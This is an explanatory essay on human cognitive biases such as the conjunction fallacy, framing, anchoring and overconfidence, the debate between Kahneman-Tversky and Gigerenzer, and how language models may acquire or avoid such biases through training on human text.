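# Human cognitive biases and whether AI systems should be built without them

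## What a cognitive bias is, and what it is measured against

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard of good reasoning. People who have just seen a high number tend to give higher estimates of an unrelated quantity (anchoring). People also choose differently between the same options when the wording changes (framing effects), and they are often more confident in their answers than their accuracy justifies (overconfidence). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the notion in the early 1970s. Researchers have since described many more biases and applied the idea in medicine, law, finance and political science.

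The list matters for artificial intelligence because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote and answers that people approved, so they may pick up human errors along with human knowledge. Whether developers should try to remove those errors is an open question, and answering it requires first defining what counts as an error. Removing them could make a system's judgment more reliable, but it could also remove habits that protect people, such as wariness of losses, or replace familiar errors with strange ones.

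### Bias, noise and other uses of the word

Suppose a bridge will cost 100 million and ten engineers estimate the cost separately. If their estimates range from 60 to 140 million and average about 100 million, they contain a lot of noise, which is unsystematic scatter in judgments of the same case. Each engineer's miss is then a random error, with no consistent direction. If all ten estimates are close to 80 million, they have little noise but a bias of about 20 million. Averaging estimates from more engineers reduces the noise but not the bias.

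In statistics, the bias of an estimation method is the gap between the average of the estimates it would give over many samples and the true value. The method's expected squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance (the spread of its estimates), so accepting some bias can reduce the error if it lowers the variance enough. For example, an unbiased method with a variance of 9 has an expected squared error of 9, while a method with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an expected squared error of 5. Statisticians often have good reason to choose the second method because its expected error is smaller.

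In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever leads a learning system to choose one generalisation over another when both fit the data. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and a learner with no basis for choosing among them could not predict the next point. Every learner therefore needs some inductive bias, though developers can change which one it has.

Social prejudice is probably the most familiar sense of "bias", and AI researchers often mean it when they use the word. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of what rationality means for artificial agents, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) point to many harmful cases in computer vision and language processing where models picked up biases from human data, and several of the best known concern gender and race. Prejudice violates a standard of fairness, whereas a cognitive bias violates a standard of reasoning.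 A recruiter who judges an applicant by resemblance to a stereotype may violate both. A lender who applies accurate group statistics to an individual may treat that person unfairly without making any error of probability, and someone who anchors on an irrelevant number does not necessarily treat any group unfairly.

Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* defines a bias, in most uses of the word, as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. Kelly separates a critical sense of the word (a referee who favours one side) from an innocent one (a coin that lands heads too often). Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the innocent sense. Whether or not Berker is right, anyone who calls a human judgment biased needs to say which norm it departs from. Such a norm is usually called a normative standard, and the common candidates are logic, probability theory and expected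 utility.

### The Linda problem

The best-known demonstration of a cognitive bias uses probability theory as its standard. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students had to pick the more probable of two statements: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% picked the second.

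Write T for "bank teller" and F for "feminist". Every way for T to be true includes either F or its absence, so

P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(T) is at least as large as P(T and F). This is the conjunction rule. Someone who gives Linda a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and a 90% chance of being a feminist if she is a teller, should give her a 4.5% chance of being both. The rule holds whatever Linda is like and whether or not the two attributes are related.

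Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people use a heuristic, a simple rule of judgment that ignores some of the information and is often good enough. People judge how probable a description is by how well it fits the person, which Tversky and Kahneman called representativeness. Adding "feminist" to a description of Linda makes it fit her better, even though it makes the description less probable. In an earlier version of the test with eight statements about Linda, the average rankings by probability and by resemblance had a correlation of 0.98.

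The effect was hard to eliminate. In what Tversky and Kahneman called "increasingly desperate manipulations", they replaced "bank teller" with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of students still rated the conjunction higher. When students chose which statement to bet on for $10, 56% chose the conjunction. Training in statistics helped more. When asked to rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9, 82% of undergraduates rated the conjunction higher, compared with 36% of social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Knowledge of the subject helped little. Practising physicians who ranked a patient's possible symptoms broke the rule in an average of 91% of direct tests.

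Errors on another problem depended much more on how the question was asked. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of them gave the larger figure for the narrower group. When the question became "how many of the 100 participants", the error rate dropped to 25%, and to 11% when students also first estimated how many participants were over 55. Much of the later argument about human rationality depends on this drop.

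### Two choices with the same final payoffs

The usual standard for choices is expected utility. A chooser gives each possible outcome a number for how much she values it, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose under risk, Kahneman and Tversky gave two problems to two different groups.

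| | Given at the start | Sure option | Gamble (even odds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain version | 1,000 | gain 500, end with 1,500 | gain 1,000 or nothing, end with 2,000 or 1,000 |
| Loss version | 2,000 | lose 500, end with 1,500 | lose 1,000 or nothing, end with 1,000 or 2,000 |

In the gain version, 84% took the sure 500, while in the loss version, 69% took the gamble. Someone who judges the options by final wealth faces the same decision in both versions. If w is her existing wealth and u her utility function, she compares u(w + 1,500) with ½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000). She should therefore choose the same way both times, taking the sure option if she is cautious and gambling if she is bold. If the two groups were alike, at least 53% of people (84 + 69 − 100) would have switched, and no utility function over final wealth can explain a strict preference that switches.

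Kahneman and Tversky (1984) attributed such results to people valuing gains and losses rather than total wealth. Under the standard theory, someone offered a $20 bet on a coin toss chooses between their present wealth and an even chance of having $20 more or $20 less. But people normally think of a bet this small as winning or losing $20. In the pair of problems above, they ignore the starting gift and consider only the gain or loss.

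The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, objects to using expected utility theory as a universal norm for choice. He points out that the founding work of von Neumann and Morgenstern does not present it as one, and that the statistician Leonard Savage, who extended the theory, dismissed that reading. This objection does not affect the example, which assumes only that describing the same final payoffs in another way should not reverse a choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, used a similarly modest standard, asking only that rational choices satisfy "some elementary requirements of consistency and coherence". In their disease programme case, most people preferred saving 200 lives for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600, but most of a second group, which read the same outcomes described as deaths, preferred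 the gamble.

### Biases of belief and biases of preference

The Linda problem is about what someone thinks is true, and the money problems are about what someone wants. Philosophers similarly distinguish epistemic rationality (reasoning well about what is true) from practical rationality (acting well). Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi connect this distinction to one in AI between systems that reason well and systems that behave well.

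Overconfidence is a bias of belief, and an experimenter can check it by counting how often people are right. A person is well calibrated if things she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, summarise a large literature in which people who express 90% confidence may be right only about 75% of the time. The gap disappears or reverses when the questions are very easy. The result also depends on how the experimenter asks about confidence. In one study they cite, psychology students answered 72% of the questions correctly. Their average confidence in single answers was 81%, which is overconfident, but their average estimate of their overall score was 63%, which is underconfident.

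Neglect of base rates is also a bias of belief. A base rate is how common something is before considering evidence about a particular case. In Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment, participants read short descriptions of people supposedly drawn at random from a group of either 30 engineers and 70 lawyers or 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Bayes' rule, which gives the way evidence should change a belief in probability theory, multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence. If a description is four times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer, the odds that the person is an engineer are 4 × 30/70 in the group with 30 engineers, a probability of about 63%, and 4 × 70/30 in the group with 70, or about 90%. Participants' answers differed only slightly between the two cases. People in later experiments used base rates more,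 and Kahneman and Tversky's own summary is that people generally underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them.

Biases of preference are harder to prove, because no fact about the world can make a preference false. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Impatience, in the sense that interests psychologists, means giving the present special weight over every later time. Expected utility theory lets people value outcomes however they like, so an experimenter can only look for a set of choices that no stable set of tastes would produce, as in the money problems. Impatience shows up as a reversal, as when someone prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow but also prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day, she will want to change her plan. A person who discounts the future at a steady rate, however steep, shows no such reversal.

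The two groups therefore call for different treatment. If a patient is wrong about how often surgery succeeds, correcting her belief helps her pursue the aims she already has. But correcting her dislike of losses may change those aims, and when two of her choices conflict, the inconsistency alone does not show which one was the mistake.

### The dispute over human rationality

In their heuristics and biases programme, Tversky and Kahneman treated errors as clues to the mental processes behind judgment, much as vision researchers use optical illusions. Gigerenzer has been the programme's most persistent critic, and the two sides debated each other in *Psychological Review* in 1996.

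In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) disputed the standard itself. Some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, and whether Linda is a bank teller is a single case. More importantly, in his view, the experimenters chose a rule in advance and ignored the content of the problem. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and "and" does not always mean what it means in logic. He cited studies in which some 20 to 50% of participants seemed to take "bank teller" to imply "not a feminist". People who read the question this way are making an intelligent guess about what the questioner meant, and the conjunction rule does not apply to their answer.

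This objection is serious for the plain version of the problem but weaker for some of the variants. Tversky and Kahneman had asked 62 of their physicians how they understood the question, and 60 reported the reading under which the rule applies. They had also run a test without the word "probability". Players chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The shorter sequence was the better bet, because any run of rolls that contains the longer one also contains the shorter one. With real money at stake, 65% chose the longer one, which has a more typical share of green.

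In their reply, Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism". They argued that if no norm governs single cases, someone who gives a 99% chance both to an event and to its opposite has made no mistake. They added that most people would accept that a given individual is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Gigerenzer answered that a sensible person might deny even this about a patient close to death, if they took the question to compare next week with the rest of the year. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, a later philosophical analysis, finds his position milder than the label suggests. On its reading, he accepts that single cases can have norms but objects that his opponents assumed them without argument.

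According to Gigerenzer, asking how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, cuts the share of people who make the error from about 85% to 20% or less. Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had found this effect themselves in 1983. They thought the wording helps people see that one group is part of the other, so they tested what happens when people estimate only one of the two. Each student considered 1,000 women like Linda. The median estimate was in the range of 13 to 20 among those asked only about bank tellers, and more than 50 among those asked only about feminist bank tellers. Of the students asked both questions, 64% obeyed the rule that feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers. Gigerenzer did not count the difference between the separate groups as a violation, because no individual had contradicted herself. Kahneman and Tversky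 compared the experiment to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better even though no patient takes both.

Gigerenzer also objected that the heuristics were so loosely defined that they could explain almost any result after the fact. A researcher can cite representativeness when people underweight base rates and anchoring on the base rate when they overweight them. He wanted models that predict in advance when an error will appear.

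I think the evidence partly supports both sides. The betting results are hard to explain away, because a player who takes the dominated bet does worse by her own standards. But Gigerenzer is right that a single wording cannot establish how people reason, and his demand for precise models still looks fair. The effect of wording also matters for policy. According to *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, the usual argument for government "nudges" rests on three assumptions: that people's intuitions are systematically biased, that education can hardly correct them, and that the biases are harmful. An error rate that falls from 65% to 11% when the question changes casts doubt on the second assumption, at least for that error.

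### Training a language model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in enormous amounts of text, while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Developers call the later stages post-training. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good replies, so that the model answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. In preference training, human or machine raters compare alternative answers. Developers commonly use these comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores new answers, and then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. In reasoning training, the model writes out long working for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct result.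 Developers vary the order of these stages and mix them.

None of these stages generally aims to make a model obey probability theory. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that language models can look irrational while meeting their training goals, because evaluators apply a different measure. A model trained to predict human text does its job when it predicts the answer most people would give about Linda. Training on checkable tasks favours the correct answer, but only where somebody has supplied a check. Bias in a model, as in a human, must therefore be judged against a stated standard, and it also helps to ask what the training rewarded.

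### Three uses of the human list

The simplest way to use the list is as a checklist of faults. A tester gives a model the Linda problem or the money problems and compares its answers with the standard. This is easy, but it raises the same difficulties as the debate about human biases. A model's answer may depend on the wording, or on a reasonable reading of "probable" that the tester did not intend. The list was also compiled by looking for human errors, so a model that does well on it may still make errors that people never make.

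Other researchers use the list to explain why models make errors. If a model shows the conjunction fallacy, its human training text is an obvious possible cause. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi contrast systems that learn statistically from human data, where biases enter through the data, with systems built from explicit logical rules, where human mistakes enter through the rules. But a model can give the same answer as a human for a different reason. Gigerenzer's complaint about one-word explanations applies even more strongly to models, since "representativeness" was a loose description even of human thinking, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed it to explain.

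A designer can also treat human shortcuts as a model to copy. One such shortcut is tallying, which means counting the reasons for each option, weighting them equally, and choosing the option with the most. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite evidence that tallying works well in many settings and carries over to new problems, and that simple rules like it can make a program's decisions easier to explain, for instance in the game of Tetris. They also report conditions under which simple rules decide accurately when the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of cues. One of these is simple dominance. If one flat is at least as good as another on rent, size and distance from work, and better on at least one of them, a rule that ignores how much each feature matters still picks the right flat.

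## Why people have biases, and which of the causes a machine shares

Whether a machine will share a human bias depends partly on why people have it. If people anchor because thinking takes time, a computer with time to spare might not, but it might if anchoring comes from how anyone has to estimate an unknown number. A language model could also show the bias without sharing its cause, by imitating people who have it.

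Psychologists have proposed several causes of bias, including the social uses of reasoning, the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others, and limits on time, computation and data. A single bias may have more than one cause, and the evidence is much better for some causes than for others.

### Limited time and computation

Exact reasoning takes a lot of computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in about a billion ways, and each further fact doubles the number. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) points out that working through one everyday situation with hundreds of variables could take more computation than a person can perform in a lifetime. Logic and probability theory alone are therefore a poor standard for any real reasoner.

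Resource rationality is the view that a reasoner should be judged by the best use of its limited time, data and computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose it as a way to understand human thought in general. Ordinary expected utility theory ranks actions. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, describes a version that ranks computations instead:

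value of a computation = expected utility of the action it leads to − cost of the computation

Suppose an hour spent comparing kettles would improve a shopper's choice by 5, and the hour is worth 15 to her. She should pick a kettle now, even though she will sometimes pick the worse one.

Researchers have worked this idea out most fully for anchoring. In the original experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, and Lieder's model gives a reason for stopping early.

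Suppose someone has to estimate how long Mars takes to orbit the sun. She knows that Earth takes 365 days and that Mars is further out. She can't work out the best estimate directly from this, but she can compare how plausible two values are. In the model, she proceeds as follows.

1. She starts at the anchor, 365 days.
2. She considers a random change to her current estimate, up or down.
3. If the new value is more plausible than the old one, she adopts it. If it is less plausible, she adopts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two plausibilities, so a value half as plausible gets adopted half the time.
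4. She repeats this for a number of steps chosen in advance to give the lowest total of expected error and time spent.

Statisticians know this procedure, apart from the early stop, as the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm and use it to draw samples from probability distributions that are too complicated to calculate directly. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters. After only a few, the estimate is still close to where it began. With t steps,

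average estimate ≈ rᵗ × anchor + (1 − rᵗ) × correct value

Here r is a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the longer the anchor keeps its influence. After t steps, the remaining bias is rᵗ times the original distance between the anchor and the correct value, so each step removes the same fraction of the remaining bias. Early steps therefore remove much more bias than later ones, but every step takes the same time.

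Mars takes about 687 days to orbit the sun, 322 more than the anchor. The table uses an assumed r of 0.8 and, for simplicity, leaves out every source of error except the remaining bias.

| Cost of one step, in days of error | Best number of steps | Average estimate | Remaining bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 | 682 | 5 days too low |
| 10 | 9 | 644 | 43 days too low |
| 30 | 4 | 555 | 132 days too low |

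In every row, she stops at the right moment given what her time is worth, but her estimate is still too close to 365.

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, calculated that the best number of steps is about ten or fewer across a wide range of time penalties. Statisticians who use the algorithm are usually advised to run thousands. They also compared the model with published answers to six questions of this kind, and its predicted adjustments correlated at 0.95 with the real ones, though six questions make a small test. A second comparison included people who had to remember a string of eight letters while they estimated. The penalty for a step relative to the penalty for an error was 0.31 for them and 0.18 for people with nothing to remember, as expected if each step is harder for a busy mind.

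The best evidence comes from two experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in which people adjusted their estimates away from an anchor less when taking time was penalized and more when errors were. This held whether they had thought of the anchor themselves or received it from the experimenter. Lieder (2020) argues that the same reasoning applies to availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

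The model explains why someone stops adjusting early, but not why she would start from a number on a wheel. Lieder answers that a number mentioned in a question is usually a clue in ordinary conversation, so starting from it is a sensible habit. That seems right for a colleague's question, but it does not make the habit sensible for someone who knows the number is random. Theorists who can freely choose how heavily a model penalizes time and mistakes could also make almost any error look optimal, much as Gigerenzer complained that vague heuristics could explain any result. The two anchoring experiments partly address this worry, because the model fixed the direction of both effects.

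Griffiths argues that machines need not share these human limits, and gives the Rubik's cube as one example. Researchers used a great deal of computing power to find the shortest solution from every position, which never takes more than 20 moves, and stored the solutions in a huge table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves because they rely on memorised sequences and intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. A system may not need these human shortcuts if its developers can buy more computation.

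But computation always takes resources, and Griffiths himself describes machines that would face human limits, such as a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so to calculate more, it has to write out more working, which takes time and money. Lieder notes that many methods that improve an answer step by step have diminishing returns, so a designer who takes that time and money into account will often stop them early too.

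A machine can share a human limit without sharing the bias it causes in people. Stopping early would make a language model anchor only if the model reached its estimates by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. Anchoring in its answers would not prove that it works this way, since it could have learned the pattern from text in which people anchored. Letting the model work longer is one way to separate the two explanations, because anchoring caused by stopping early should shrink, while anchoring learned from text might not.

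### Limited data

People also have to learn from limited experience, which Griffiths puts at well under a million hours at most. They have to learn some things much faster, such as how to recognise a tiger, because they wouldn't survive thousands of encounters with one. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Griffiths estimates that a person would need more than 5,000 years of continuous speaking to say as much.

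Scarce data can make a biased method the better one. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, base their defence of heuristics on the statistical trade-off between bias and variance, whose full formula also has a term for noise:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Variance is again the spread of a method's results across samples, while noise here means scatter in the observations themselves, which no method can predict. (The scatter among the ten engineers' estimates of the bridge would count as variance in this formula.)

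The amount of data affects which method is better, but noise does not, because it adds the same amount to every method's error. Leaving noise aside, a method with a bias of 0 and a variance of 9 has an error of 9, and one with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an error of 5. If both methods have four times as much data and their variance falls to a quarter, as it does for a simple average, the errors become 2.25 and 4.25, and the unbiased method is better.

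Gigerenzer and Brighton show the effect with temperatures over a year. They invented a location whose true temperature curve was a cubic, then fitted other curves to samples of 30 noisy observations. A quadratic is too simple to match a cubic, so it is biased. It still predicted the temperature better than a tenth-degree curve, which can match the cubic but also fits the noise in each sample.

They see the same advantage in a heuristic called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to judge which of two cities is larger. She ranks the cues by how often each has pointed to the right answer when it distinguished between two cities. She then goes down the list to the first cue that separates these two, such as only one having a football team in the top league, and judges by that cue alone. Across 20 prediction tasks, both take-the-best and tallying predicted new cases better than multiple regression,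 a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit past data, although regression fitted the known cases better. Take-the-best needed 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two.

On the city problem, take-the-best also beat a neural network and several other learning programs. Those programs were tiny by current standards, and none had the general knowledge that a language model gains from pretraining, so the result may not carry over to current systems. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment in which take-the-best lost to a more thorough version of itself.

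In Lieder's model, more thinking brings the average estimate closer to the truth, and the only reason to stop is the time it takes. Gigerenzer and Brighton, by contrast, claim that extra information and computation can make predictions worse even when they take no time or effort. A machine that computes fast enough would therefore have no reason to anchor, but it would still have reason to use simple rules wherever data are scarce.

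Data can be scarce for machines too. Griffiths mentions cosmology, particle physics, and software that has to adapt to a new user before the user gives up on it. A language model may have been trained on billions of pages and still have only a few facts about the case in front of it. It then needs some inductive bias, but not necessarily a human one. Metalearning uses two training loops. The inner loop learns individual tasks from a few examples each, and the outer loop adjusts the starting point so that the inner loop learns faster. Griffiths compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to learning within a lifetime. Developers can use metalearning to fit a system's inductive bias to the tasks it will face.

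Scarce data excuse only some errors. However little is known about Linda, she cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Scarce data also do not justify reversing a choice because the wording changed.

### Unequal costs of error

A hiker sees a curved shape on the path. If she takes a snake for a stick, the mistake costs her 100, and if she takes a stick for a snake, it costs her 1. Let p be the probability that the shape is a snake. Ignoring it has an expected cost of 100p, and jumping back has an expected cost of 1 − p. She should jump whenever

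100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101, or about 1%.

If there is a 5% chance that the shape is dangerous, her expected loss is 5 if she ignores it and 0.95 if she jumps. She is right to jump, even though 19 of every 20 such jumps will be away from sticks and an observer who counted her mistakes would call her biased.

Haselton and Nettle's error management theory concerns judgments made under uncertainty in which, over evolutionary history, one kind of mistake did more harm than the other. In such cases, according to *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful mistake. The paper uses this logic to explain a wide range of biases, from misjudging when an approaching object will arrive to misjudging future social outcomes.

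The hiker could reach the same behaviour in two ways. She could correctly believe there is a 1% chance of a snake and jump whenever the chance is at least that high. Or she could jump only when a snake seems more likely than not, but overestimate the danger so much that a 1% chance feels like 50%. McKay and Efferson therefore distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. Cautious behaviour alone is not evidence of distorted belief, because an accurate reasoner who weighs the costs would behave just as cautiously. In their view, the theory's new claim is that distorted beliefs can be adaptive, and this requires the further assumption that evolution could not supply accurate ones.

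A designer can often avoid that constraint by having one part of a system estimate the probability and another decide what to do about it. This helps when several decisions depend on the same estimate. A program that reads medical scans might assign a harm of 100 to a missed tumour, 1 to an unnecessary second scan and 50 to an unnecessary operation. A second scan is then worthwhile if the probability of a tumour is above about 1%, and an operation if it is above 50/150, or about 33%. If the true probability is 2%, an accurate program recommends the scan but not the operation. A program that exaggerates as much as the second hiker multiplies the odds by 100, so it reports a probability of about 67% and recommends the operation.

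This separation is easiest in a system that outputs a number. A language model usually gives its estimate and its advice in the same reply. If its training penalises missed dangers much more than false alarms, it may learn to overstate the danger instead of stating it accurately and advising caution. Even complete separation works only if the designer knows how harmful each kind of error is and the system can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, so some people would keep extra caution as a safeguard.

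A model can still pick up exaggerated fears from people's writing. If error management theory is right, those fears reflect how harmful certain mistakes were to our ancestors, which may have little to do with how harmful the same mistakes are to the model's users.

### Social purposes

People who think hard about a question often end up more convinced of what they already believed. That would be strange if reasoning existed to correct beliefs. In *Why do humans reason*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that its function is to produce and evaluate arguments meant to persuade. They consider this adaptive because humans depend heavily on communication and are vulnerable to misinformation.

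Their theory fits another human limit Griffiths describes, that people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. A listener who cannot inspect a speaker's evidence has to judge the speaker's arguments, so the speaker has to supply some.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's own view, makes more sense in this light. Suppose a couple are choosing between two flats. One collects reasons for the flat near the station, and the other collects reasons for the flat by the park. Each search is one-sided, but together they cover both flats, with less work for each person. The bias becomes a problem when someone reasons this way alone. Self-serving judgments, such as crediting a success to skill and blaming a failure on bad luck, could likewise help someone defend their reputation.

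Claims about what reasoning evolved to do are hard to test, and confirmation bias has other possible explanations. For instance, checking one hypothesis takes less effort than checking two, so limited computation could produce much the same behaviour.

A machine trained to forecast the weather has no reputation to protect and no side in a dispute. A language model does not acquire either merely by learning to predict text. But many of the texts it learns from, such as advertisements, legal briefs and opinion columns, are attempts to persuade, so it can learn to imitate their one-sided arguments. Developers can also create an incentive to argue this way. If raters reward the more convincing of two answers, or if a company trains a system to win negotiations, selective use of evidence may improve the system's score.

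### A rival explanation: missing self-monitoring

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) argues that the underlying cause of bias in models is how they process information, though people often blame the human text the models learned from or the humans who rated their answers. According to the paper, models lack monitoring, which means checking whether information and reasoning are sound, and control, which means correcting or discarding what fails the check. The idea comes from research on people. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler described them as fairly accurate in using large amounts of information but almost blind to its history and validity.

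Scholten and colleagues trace five problems to this gap. Models rely on invalid sources, give too much weight to repeated information, neglect base rates, favour whatever appears most often in the data, and confuse patterns in a whole population with patterns in its subgroups.

Their example of repetition concerns military spending. Three collections of text contain four different arguments for raising it and six against, and six different arguments for cutting it and four against. Counting each argument once favours cutting. But all three collections contain the four arguments for raising spending and only two of the arguments against it, while the other four appear once each. Counting every copy therefore gives 12 for raising and 10 against. The reverse happens with cutting, which gets 10 for and 12 against. A model that learns from every copy would tend to favour raising spending.

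Gaps in training data might also explain some overconfidence. On programming forums, people who know the answer to a question post it, and people who don't know mostly post nothing. A model trained on these forums learns from many confident answers and very few admissions of ignorance, so when a question is rare or has no solution, it may invent a function that does not exist.

Both examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't measure its strength. Scholten and colleagues also claim that a model in effect treats every text it processes as true, which seems too strong. To predict text well, a model has to learn that a sentence about vaccines continues differently in a medical journal than on a conspiracy forum. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for telling sources apart, but not for preferring the reliable ones. Reasoning training can also reward a model for catching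 its own mistakes, at least on tasks where someone has supplied a way to check the answer.

Missing self-monitoring and human data also overlap as explanations, because repetition can mislead a model only if its data contain repeats. An experimenter could separate them by training a model on accurate instrument readings, with some records duplicated many times. The model would have no human error to copy, but ordinary training would probably still give the duplicated records too much weight, since every copy adjusts the model again. Removing human mistakes from the data would not correct this kind of bias, but removing duplicates or teaching the model to discount them might.

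### What the causes predict

If people and machines share the cause of a bias, a model can develop that bias even when its training data contains no examples of it. Otherwise the model has to get the bias from the data, so it matters whether people's writing shows it. Overconfident claims are easy to find in print. Anchoring is probably harder to find, because a written estimate seldom records which number its author had just seen, although accounts of haggling do. Some biases leave almost no trace in writing because people do not notice them.

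The predictions in the table are for a language model trained mainly on human text. A bias with several causes can belong in more than one row.

| | Cause in people | Resulting bias | Prediction for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cause shared** | Computation is costly | Estimates stay too close to their starting point | Appears if the model estimates by adjusting, and shrinks with more computation |
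| **Cause shared** | Few data on the case at hand | Simple rules that ignore some cues | Some bias remains useful, though perhaps not the human one, and the need for it falls as data grow |
| **Cause shared** | No check on where information came from | Too much weight on repeated claims | Appears even when the data contain no human errors, and shrinks if developers add such checks |
| **Cause absent, traces in the data** | Unequal costs of error during human evolution | Exaggerated fears | Appears where people wrote their fears down, whatever mistakes cost the user |
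| **Cause absent, traces in the data** | Reasoning serves to persuade and to protect a reputation | One-sided use of evidence | Appears as imitation, and grows stronger if training rewards persuasion |
| **Cause absent, no traces** | Alcohol reduces mental effort | Smaller adjustments away from an anchor | Does not appear |
| **Cause absent, no traces** | Unequal costs of error in perception | Misjudging when an approaching object will arrive | Does not appear, unless training on other data introduces it |

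## How biases pass from human text into a model

A language model can imitate human biases because pretraining rewards it for predicting what people write, mistakes included. Programs that learn from clicks and purchases can similarly pick up biases from what people do. How strongly a program shows a bias depends on how often the bias appears in its data and, for a language model, on the kind of writing the prompt leads it to imitate.

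### Why prediction reproduces errors

During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training algorithm then penalises it according to the probability p that it gave to the text that actually followed:

penalty = −ln p

This penalty, which developers call the loss, is zero if the model gave the right continuation a probability p of 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

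Suppose a reasoning problem appears many times in the training text, each time with somebody's answer. Intuitive answerers wrote 30% of the answers and err 85% of the time, while careful writers wrote the rest and are always right. The wrong answer then follows the problem in 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5% of cases. If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of p, its average penalty is

−0.255 ln p − 0.745 ln(1 − p)

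The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.57, when p is 0.255. A model that assigned a probability of only 1% to the wrong answer would be a better reasoner, but its average penalty would be about twice as high, at 1.18. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the human error rate even if it could work out the correct answer.

The model can still answer correctly, because the same text includes textbooks that explain the error, and the words before a problem usually hint at who is writing. If careful writers are nine times as likely as careless ones to produce a given prompt, then by Bayes' rule that prompt multiplies the odds that the answer comes from a careful writer by nine.

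| Wording of the prompt | Chance of an intuitive answerer | Predicted error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No clue about the writer | 30% | 25.5% |
| Nine times as common among careful writers | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| Nine times as common among intuitive answerers | 79% | 67.5% |

The error rate also depends on how the software turns these probabilities into an answer. If it draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, the model errs at the rates predicted in the table. If it always takes the most probable answer, the model never errs with the first two prompts and always errs with the third. Always taking the most probable answer can therefore remove a bias that a minority of writers show, and can make a bias that most writers show appear in every answer.

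Famous problems are also poor tests because textbooks print their solutions. A model's training data may contain the solution to the Linda problem hundreds of times, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new problem of the same kind.

### Believable conclusions

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems for this reason and gave them to both people and models. A content effect occurs when the subject of an argument sways a judgment that should depend only on its logical form. Here are two arguments with the same form:

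- All nurses drink water. Some people who drink water own bicycles. Therefore some nurses own bicycles.
- All nurses drink water. Some people who drink water are newborn babies. Therefore some nurses are newborn babies.

Both arguments are invalid, because the water drinkers in the second sentence need not include any nurses. People spot the flaw much more easily when the conclusion is absurd. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

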